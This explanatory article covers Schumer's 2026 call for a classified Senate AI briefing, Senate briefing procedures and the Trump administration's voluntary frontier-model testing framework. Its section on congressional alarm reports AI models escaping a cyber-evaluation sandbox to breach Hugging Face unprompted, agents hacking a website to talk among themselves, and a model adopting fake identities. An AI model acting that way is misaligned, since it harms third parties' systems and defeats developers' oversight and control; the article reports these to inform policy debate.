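# Chuck Schumer's September 2026 demand for a classified AI briefing for all senators

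## How the Senate is briefed in secret, and what led to the demand

Chuck Schumer of New York leads the Democrats in the United States Senate. In September 2026 they were in the minority, and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, controlled the chamber's schedule. On 14 September Schumer called on President Donald Trump's administration to give all 100 senators a classified briefing on artificial intelligence. He wanted to know how the administration tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), keeps American AI technology from China, and would defend the country against cyberattacks that use AI. His statement named no officials to attend and gave no date, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

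Schumer could not force the briefing he publicly requested. The executive branch had to agree to send someone, and the majority controls most of the Senate's tools for compelling officials to appear.

### How an all-senators briefing works

An all-senators briefing is a closed meeting for the whole Senate at which officials or experts explain an issue and take questions. The briefing is classified when officials share secret government information. Classified briefings take place in a secure room, and senators may not repeat the secret parts in public. They are usually about wars or foreign crises, though senators also had one on AI in 2023.

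These briefings follow a loose custom. Any senator can ask for one, but a request from a party leader or committee chair carries more weight. The administration decides whether to send anyone, whom to send and when. The party leaders' offices then fit the meeting into the Senate's schedule and tell their members.

The briefing on the American strikes against Iran in June 2025 shows how much the administration controls these briefings. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on Saturday 21 June. On Monday Schumer publicly asked for an immediate classified briefing for himself, and on Tuesday he said he had not received one. A classified briefing for all senators was already scheduled for the afternoon of Tuesday 24 June, but the administration moved it to Thursday so that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who were both in Europe, could attend.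 Schumer called the delay "evasive" and "derelict", according to Axios' *Schumer fumes over postponed Iran briefing from White House* (2025).

Part of his complaint was about who would attend. Schumer wanted the two secretaries to join Tuesday's officials, not replace them. He expected "talking points" from Hegseth and preferred to hear from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to PBS's *Schumer blasts last-minute postponement of classified briefings on Iran*. A cabinet secretary can speak for the administration, but the people who know the details often rank lower. Fifteen months later, Schumer asked for senior officials to brief senators on AI.

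Hegseth, Rubio, Caine and John Ratcliffe, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, briefed the senators at the Capitol on Thursday 26 June. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had been due at the briefing planned for Tuesday but did not attend on Thursday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran briefing reveals GOP confidence and Democratic skepticism over nuclear setback* (2025). *Some senators see initial Iran strike assessment, but won't share details* (Peller, Pecorin and Parkinson, 2025) reported that members of the Senate leadership and of the Intelligence Committee had already read the military's first classified assessment of the damage on Tuesday night.

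Afterwards, senators could share their conclusions but not the secret material behind them. Tom Cotton, a Republican, told reporters, "without any classified information whatsoever", that the United States had struck a major blow against Iran's nuclear program. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said after the same briefing that Iran still had "significant remaining capability". AP's *Trump officials give their first classified briefing to Congress* (2025) reports both remarks. The public could not tell which senator's view the evidence favored.

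A senator may also describe what officials failed to provide. Schumer said on the Senate floor that he had asked what information could verify Trump's claim to have obliterated the program and "did not receive an answer", according to Grabien's *The Senate Classified Briefing on Iran ‘Raised More Questions than It Answered’*. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, he told the Senate that an all-senators briefing had left members with "zero clarity" about Trump's goal, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump*.

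### Did the minority get what it asked for?

In June 2025 Schumer pressed for a briefing, and senators had one within five days of the strikes on Iran. But the briefing had already been rescheduled when he protested the delay, and his protest changed neither the new date nor the list of officials. An upcoming vote also helped him, because it gave the administration a reason to attend. Senators were about to vote on a resolution that Trump should seek authorization from Congress before any further military action against Iran, and Axios reported that many of them were waiting for the briefing before they decided.

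Schumer also argued that the administration was legally obliged to tell Congress what was happening. But Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, described the administration's calls to leading Democrats around the time of the strikes as a courtesy. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult and report to Congress on the use of armed force, but it does not entitle senators to hear how the government tests AI models.

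The sequence of request and response is clearer in a second case, from June 2026. Trump announced an "understanding" with Iran to end the war but released no text. Two days later, Schumer called on him to brief all of Congress and to hold a separate classified meeting with the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Senate Democrats published his speech as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Demanding Answers From The Trump Administration*. At the end of the month, the administration arranged for Rubio and the envoy Steve Witkoff to brief Congress remotely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio, Steve Witkoff set to brief Congress on Iran*.

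In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Trump Admin Delivers Delayed And Deficient Briefing*, Schumer called the briefing "delayed, deficient, and devoid of details" and said that Rubio should make the same case under oath and in public before the Foreign Relations Committee. The briefing came a couple of weeks after the minority's request, but it is unclear whether the request caused it, since an administration announcing the end of a war would probably have had to explain itself to Congress anyway. The briefing was also held remotely, so it is an imperfect comparison for a classified session in a secure room.

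### What a minority leader can and cannot do

The Senate's written rules give party leaders little power. The majority leader controls the schedule mainly through a precedent that the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first when several senators seek to speak. This lets the majority leader propose what the Senate will take up next before anyone else can. A minority leader can object, delay and bargain, because much of the Senate's routine business moves quickly only when no senator objects. That gives the minority leader leverage over the majority, but no authority over an official in another branch of government.

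Rule XXVI of the Senate's standing rules lets each standing committee issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A subpoena ordinarily needs the chair's support or a committee vote, and the majority party chairs these committees and holds most of their seats. Republicans held the majority in September 2026, so Schumer needed their help to compel anyone to testify about AI.

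A 1928 law, now section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code, gives the minority a narrower way to get information. It directs executive agencies to supply information requested by any five members of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on a subject within the committee's jurisdiction. The courts have not settled how far members can enforce such a request. Even a successful request produces only written information, without giving senators an official to question.

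The Senate has one procedure that the minority can start by itself, the closed or secret session, which is easy to confuse with a classified briefing. Under Rule XXI, any senator may move to go into closed session. If another senator seconds the motion, the Senate does so at once, without debate, and the presiding officer cannot refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2014), staff then clear the chamber and galleries, and the doors close. Only senators stay, along with the officers and employees whom the rules list or whom the presiding officer considers essential.

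Democrats used this on 1 November 2005, when they were also in the minority, to force a secret session on Iraq war intelligence without notice. It was one of 57 that the Senate held between 1929 and the end of 2014, most of them on national security or impeachment.

A secret session did not suit Schumer's purpose because it brings no administration officials into the room. Senators can tell one another only what they already know, and the complaint was that they did not know enough about the testing of AI models. The majority can also end the session at any time, since a motion to reopen the doors needs only a simple majority and allows no debate. The House distinguished a secret session from a briefing in March 1999, when members met behind closed doors to hear about ballistic missile threats. The Congressional Research Service explains that the meeting did not count as a secret session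 because a former defense secretary who chaired an outside commission ran it.

The proceedings of a closed Senate session stay sealed unless the Senate votes to release them. A member who reveals anything discussed there, classified or not, risks penalties ranging from loss of seniority to expulsion. At a classified briefing, the restriction covers only the classified information, which is why Cotton, Murphy and Schumer could all speak publicly within hours of the briefing on Iran.

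Any senator can also invite outside experts to brief colleagues. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had already arranged for experts to brief senators privately about AI on 16 September, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* a week beforehand. Outside researchers can describe what AI models do and what the companies have disclosed, but they could not give the administration's account of its own testing or its cyber defenses, which Schumer was asking for.

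### What had alarmed Congress

OpenAI's report about its own models shaped the mood in Congress more than any other event. On 21 July 2026 the company, which develops ChatGPT, said that models it had not yet released had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) covered the news the same day.

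According to OpenAI, nobody had told the models to do this. On 3 August, six weeks before Schumer asked for a briefing, the Senate Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent the administration a letter, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They mainly asked what legal authority and standards the government was using to restrict access to advanced models. They also cited the breach as a "dramatic example" of the risks and wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive". In the House, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to a pending AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's 24 August report, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

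The breach bears on two of Schumer's three questions because it resulted from a test of cyberattack skills. It also shows a difficulty with using testing as a safeguard. The administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but the models that reached Hugging Face were still unreleased and under their developer's control. A review timed for release could come too late for this kind of incident. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework addressed the problem because the administration had not published it.

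More cases followed while the Senate was on its summer recess. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) listed several on 4 September. Reuters had just revealed that OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without saying so. Britain's AI Security Institute had described an Anthropic model taking on multiple fake identities. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor. Some of the company's employees were "deeply concerned" about it.

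Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then left Anthropic because he thought neither company was taking the dangers seriously. In a widely read thread on X, he suggested that a pause in AI development could be a solution. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's disclosure because it reports what insiders fear, not what a model did. Still, Coxon had worked among the people whose views he described, and he had given up his job.

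Sanders cited Coxon's thread when he invited senators to his briefing. He wrote of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" and said Congress needed serious discussions. Curi reported that he had lined up three experts: Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "Godfather of AI"; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

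By the weekend of 12 and 13 September the heads of AI companies had joined in. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on television that Sunday that lawmakers should act so that "we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". He was paraphrasing the CEOs in a way that suited his argument. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, were more guarded. They wrote that the chief executives suddenly appeared to agree about regulating the industry, but found no matching agreement among legislators. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups doubted the talks and worried that the outcome would let the industry police itself.

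When the Senate returned on Monday 14 September, Congress was in "freakout mode" over AI, according to Pergram (2026) in *Congress meets AI as fears of human extinction jolt Capitol Hill*. Schumer issued his demand that day, citing industry leaders' warnings about the pace and risks of AI development.

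## What Schumer asked the administration to explain

Schumer based his case on warnings from inside the AI industry. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed. Two days later Schumer said that warning bells were "ringing louder than they ever have", that the Trump administration was "looking the other way", and that "if Trump does not act, Congress must", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

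There is a good argument for his request even if those warnings are wrong. The government had not published its scheme for testing frontier models, so most senators could not judge whether it was any good. Some were already drafting an AI safety law. A senator can doubt that AI threatens humanity and still want to know what tests the government runs before deciding whether to require more. The executive branch also has most of the facts on export controls and cyber defense, some of them secret. Schumer wanted senior officials to answer senators' questions on all of this, and said that innovation needed "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public", according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*.

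His charge that the administration was "looking the other way" is hard to reconcile with his first question, about a testing scheme the administration had set up. He had better grounds for saying he could not tell how much the scheme did. He also offered no independent finding that a particular model had caused harm or defied instructions. The five Senate Democrats who wrote to the administration in August had cited stronger evidence, the Hugging Face breach, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

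### How the government tests frontier models

Schumer first asked the administration to explain the framework for testing frontier models before developers release them to users. He wanted to know how officials assess potentially severe risks and what safeguards are in place.

A full answer would explain which models the scheme covers, who tests them and what the testers look for. They might check only whether a model can help with cyberattacks, or also whether it can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Senators would also need to know what happens after a bad result. Because the scheme is voluntary, that includes whether any developer has held back a model because of the government's findings, and whether officials could act if a developer released one anyway. Even the number of models reviewed so far would be informative, and it would reveal very little sensitive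 information.

Because Schumer asked only about testing before deployment, a full answer could still miss incidents with unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach. A coalition of advocacy groups asked for more in a 16 September letter to Thune and Schumer, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that models need more examination before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged federal agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and "sandbox evasion", in which a model gets around the limits of its closed test environment. Johnson (2026) reported their letter in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

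The coalition also complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If that is right, the administration may be unable to give senators a full account, because under a voluntary scheme officials depend heavily on what the companies choose to show them.

Some of the answer would plausibly be secret. The exact tasks used to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon could be useful to someone trying to make one, and a developer could train a model to pass them. Officials would have similar reasons to keep secret a model's unrepaired weaknesses and any methods that intelligence agencies contributed. It is harder to see why the basic rules, such as which models need testing and what happens when one does badly, should be classified. Companies may want their own information kept confidential, but that is different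 from classifying it.

In August, the five Democrats asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They wanted "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", MeriTalk reported. Schumer asked for a classified session to cover everything, although senators could still repeat the unclassified parts afterwards.

The government's AI safety center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. By November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A full answer to senators would now also need to explain who sees the test results first and who can overrule the testers.

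### How it keeps American technology from China

Schumer's second question was about export controls. He asked what the administration was doing to stop advanced AI chips, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and other critical American technology from reaching China and supporting its technological and military development. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and a country with the right manufacturing equipment can make its own chips. Schumer did not propose a new restriction.

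Schumer had already attacked the administration on this subject in December 2025, the day after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which developers use to train AI models. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*, he told the Senate that Trump was "selling out America" and that China would use the chips to strengthen its military. His September question was partly a challenge to a decision he opposed, but it was still reasonable, since a government that allows some sales and forbids others should be able to explain how it decides.

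To answer properly, officials would have to say which chips and chipmaking machines companies may now sell to China, on what conditions, and how many have gone there. They would also need to cover smuggling and Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad. Some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so officials would also need to explain how far those governments are cooperating. The hardest part would be showing whether the controls have slowed China's AI developers or its military.

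That last part is also the most likely to be secret, because it depends on what American intelligence agencies know about China and how they found out. Officials would also not want to expose investigations into smugglers, though the export rules themselves are public.

In their August letter, which Senator Schiff's office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the five Democrats worried that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable" handling of access to American models gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Schumer's question was mainly about hardware, but their point means that China could benefit from clumsy American restrictions as well as from American exports. A briefing only about what China is obtaining would miss that.

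### How it would defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks

In his third question, Schumer asked for the government's plan to protect hospitals, schools, election systems, energy grids, water systems and telecommunications networks from cyberattacks that use AI. He listed these as potential targets and did not report a new attack on any of them.

Schumer had raised much of this four months earlier, in a 7 May letter to Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security (Senate Democrats, 2026). Anthropic had announced its Claude Mythos Preview model about a month before, and Schumer wrote that advanced models would "rapidly surpass humans" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. CyberScoop reported that he wanted a plan by 1 July for working with state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

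Schumer doubted that the department could do the job. The federal government had cut funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings about cyber threats to state and local governments. The department's own cyber agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed director throughout Trump's second term. Schumer cited researchers' estimates that models able to find software weaknesses could be broadly available within six to 12 months, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*. Counting from his letter, that range began in November 2026. He also wanted every level of government to have access to the new AI tools so that defenders could prepare "before it's too late", as quoted in Route Fifty's *‘No time to waste’ in prepping governments for AI cyber threats* (2026).

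Judging by his May letter, a useful answer in September would have covered whether the plan he wanted by 1 July existed, who was in charge, what had replaced the lost funding, which defenders could use the most capable models, and how quickly a warning would reach a small water utility.

Much of such a plan would have to be unclassified to work, because local governments run many water systems and most public schools, private companies run much of the power grid, and few of the people involved have security clearances. The government would have better reasons to classify unrepaired weaknesses in particular systems, what it knows about foreign hackers' activities, and its own ability to retaliate.

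Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also raised this worry ten days after Schumer's statement, warning that AI-enabled attacks could target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

### Were these all questions about "AI risks"?

The warnings that had alarmed Congress were largely about people losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Only Schumer's question about testing bears directly on that danger, and it also covers others. A test for severe risks might check whether a model acts against its developer's instructions, but it might also check whether the model would help a terrorist who asked.

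The question about China concerns a foreign rival, and Schumer would object to China having the chips even if they worked exactly as intended. The question about cyberattacks mainly concerns criminals and hostile governments that use AI as a tool, although the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can also carry out an attack nobody ordered. A hospital would need many of the same defenses against either kind of attack, but threatening to retaliate might deter a foreign government and would not stop a model acting on its own.

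"AI risks" therefore describes the testing question well and the cyberattack question reasonably well, but it fits the China question only loosely. Concern about China and concern about control can lead to opposite policies. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", while Amodei wanted companies to slow down. Schumer asked about both dangers without saying which should come first if they conflicted. He also did not ask whether the administration agreed that companies should slow down, or what it would do to help them do so, though this was the most obvious question raised by Amodei's essay.

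### No names, no date and no bill

Schumer asked for senior officials without saying which ones. The five Democrats had been more specific in August, when they wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Specifying the officials would have helped because no single official could answer all three questions. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips and contains the AI safety center, the Department of Homeland Security helps protect infrastructure, and the intelligence agencies know most about China's military.

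The omission was not very unusual, though. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* listed four officials who would speak at the 2023 briefing, but the White House had already agreed to that meeting, while Schumer was still asking for one in September 2026.

A bigger weakness was that Schumer set no deadline, although he had given Mullin one in May. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, on 3 November, and the House had only four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. Most members of Congress were due to leave that week until after the election, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Unless the administration responded within days, a briefing for all senators would probably have to wait until mid-November or later.

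He did not propose a bill either. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was already working on an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Thune. Four days before Schumer's statement, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not yet published its text. Democrats disagreed about how far to go. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, while others preferred tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Senators on either side of that disagreement could support a request for information.

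AI was also becoming an election issue. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat running for re-election, called for sweeping action, and former President Barack Obama encouraged possible presidential candidates to develop a "very clear plan" for AI. But concern about AI crossed party lines. The week before Schumer's statement, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

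### How the demands developed after September

It is unclear whether Schumer himself repeated his call for a briefing in the following weeks. Other Democrats continued to press the White House about the testing framework, which was still secret on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Schumer had asked the administration to explain what it was already doing, but Cantwell and Rounds went further the next week and wanted it to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory.

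On 19 November, after the elections, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He said Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI. His suggestions included support for outside testing of models, measures against cyber and biological threats, and a select committee on AI. He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the process. With a majority, Democrats could seek subpoenas for the answers Schumer could only request in September.

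## The administration's position: presidential control and a confidential testing framework

Neither the White House nor any federal agency is known to have replied publicly to Schumer's request, though officials may have answered him privately. Officials spoke about AI often that autumn, and their remarks show what the administration thought about controlling it, but they were not responding to Schumer.

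On the morning of 14 September, the day of Schumer's statement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one "in spades". Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that Trump had dismissed the issue as a "hoax" and insisted that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI.

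The post makes more sense as a claim that Trump, rather than Congress, should decide what controls AI companies face. Taken literally, it would mean that the government need not test AI models at all, but by September Trump's administration had set up a testing framework and forced one company to take two models offline.

An advantage of presidential control is speed, since a president can act within days on a dangerous model, while Congress can take years to pass a law. The drawback is that the controls then depend on the judgment of one person and a few appointees, who can change them at any time.

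The post does not address whether senators should have a briefing. Trump also claimed wide authority to use force against Iran, but his officials still briefed the Senate about it. However, many senators wanted information about AI to help them write a law, and a president who thinks that law is unnecessary has little reason to help them.

### Why the administration preferred voluntary cooperation

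In the spring, Trump had turned down a stricter draft executive order that would have required a 90-day government review of frontier models before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them. He called off the signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting.

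Trump gave his reasons in the order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He wrote that the United States led the world in AI because of its talented industry and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also acknowledged that advanced AI raised new national security problems, and wanted agencies to work with the companies to deal with them.

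This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Officials need developers' help to test a model properly, and companies are more likely to help if they don't see officials as an obstacle. A voluntary scheme also needs no new law. A mandatory 90-day review would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, while Chinese developers kept working.

Companies can refuse to take part, which is the obvious problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short guide to the order for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers opted out, if the criteria covered too few models, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

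### How the testing framework works

The executive order is the best public guide to the framework. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, acts for the Pentagon. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, acts for Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI safety center, has only a consulting role.

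The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the definition to the agencies, which must create a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The NSA director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

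If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does, though news reports often described it as 30 days before launch. The developer and the government then choose these partners together. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. Early access is meant to let partners use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar one.

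The government does not approve the model at any point. Trump specifically ruled out reading this part of the order as authorizing a mandatory license or permit to develop or release a model. The order also does not set out what happens if a model does badly. Officials could presumably urge the developer to delay it or add safeguards, but they would need some other legal power to require either step.

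The order also partly explains what the government tests for. The classified tests measure how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The order does not mention testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its developer's instructions. The agencies may have added such tests when they wrote the framework, but the order did not direct them to. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a wider move away from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, and toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI had put more weight on safety, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

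This is a serious limitation, given what had alarmed Congress. A test of hacking skills would probably have flagged the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but it would not necessarily have shown that they might leave the test environment without being told to. Developers can submit models that are still under development, so officials could in principle examine one before such an incident, but only if the developer chose to submit it. The order does not require companies to report incidents.

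Before this order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to provide major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the government to tell the public about its testing. The new framework could reach more companies, but it still did not require public disclosure.

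### What the order says about cyber defense

The order also partly addresses Schumer's third question, about protecting hospitals and power grids. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian government networks and to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, which could include the most capable models where appropriate. He named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the infrastructure operators who should benefit.

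He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify them, and distribute fixes. This could greatly help a small water utility, which is unlikely to have anyone who can do this work.

The Congressional Research Service found, however, that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in the next fiscal year. The 30-day deadline for both tasks was 2 July. Senators could have learned from a briefing how much of this work the agencies had done by September and whether local governments were getting any of the tools.

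### What companies agreed to, and what stayed secret

In early July, talks between the government and AI companies were progressing. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks aimed to set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and to clarify who could access them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent edits late that month.

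On Monday 3 August an official said the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The agencies had met their 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

The administration met privately with AI companies the next day, and the three that had edited the draft reportedly attended. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a White House official who told Politico that the administration was working with "many more" companies than those three. Reviewing a draft and attending a meeting do not commit a company to handing over its next model, and the public does not know which companies, if any, made that commitment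 in August.

It is also unclear why the administration kept the whole framework secret. The executive order accounts for some of the secrecy, since it classifies the tests of cyber capabilities and promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property.

Neither reason applies to the basic rules, some of which the order had already made public, including the 30-day limit and the NSA's role. The administration might have wanted to keep changing the rules without defending each version in public. That would be convenient while the scheme is new, but it is a weak reason to hide the scheme from the senators who may have to decide whether to replace it.

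*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favored big companies because they had read the rules, while most developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, had not seen them. A company that knows what the government will look for can prepare for it. By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework.

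The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, four days before Schumer's statement, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished on 6 October, when Gold reported that two Democratic senators were asking officials how much the industry had influenced it. It is unclear whether the administration has released it since.

### The June order against Anthropic's models

The administration used compulsion as well as voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which the government more often applies to goods such as chips. Gioino reports that Anthropic took both models offline worldwide.

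The order was about foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. A company with a very large number of users may have no reliable way to tell which of them are foreign nationals, so shutting off everyone could be the only safe way to comply. Export controls can also apply to foreigners inside the United States, including a company's own employees.

The Congressional Research Service described the order as a response to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, the same danger the testing framework was meant to detect. Under the framework, a developer chooses whether to show the government a model, and the government has no power to block it. The June order instead required a developer to withdraw models that customers were already using.

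Critics took this as proof that the administration's policy was unpredictable. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August cited the June order and a separate request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 system to vetted partners. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" had a chilling effect on the industry. But he thought customers were drawn to Chinese models more by their low price than by the sudden restrictions the senators complained about.

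The charge of unpredictability is fair for June. There was no finished framework then, and Anthropic's customers lost access to models they may have built into their own products. It is less clear whether the charge still held in September. An early look at each new model should give officials time to raise concerns before anyone depends on it, so the framework could have made sudden orders like June's less likely.

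The June order also makes the framework look less voluntary. A company that knows the Commerce Department can pull its models may cooperate to avoid that, or it may decide that showing officials how well its model can hack would give them grounds for another order. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. The companies' experience since August would be the best evidence, and the administration has most of it.

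### The Super Intelligence Force

In the last week of September, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. The accord is separate from the testing framework and is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding".

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, named after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

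Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that held back innovation. The group would have 120 days to report on the technology, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relayed the interview.

Those 120 days began on Thursday 15 October, when the group held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, rather than with Trump's announcement (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027, more than a month after the new Congress takes office. Some of the senators for whom Schumer wanted a briefing will have left by then.

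It is not entirely clear what is due in February. According to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the White House said of the meeting that members had established the group for 120 days, which sounds more like a limit on how long it exists than a deadline for its report. The two may coincide if the group disbands after finishing the report.

At the meeting, the members divided up the work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, and will develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on carrying out the accord.

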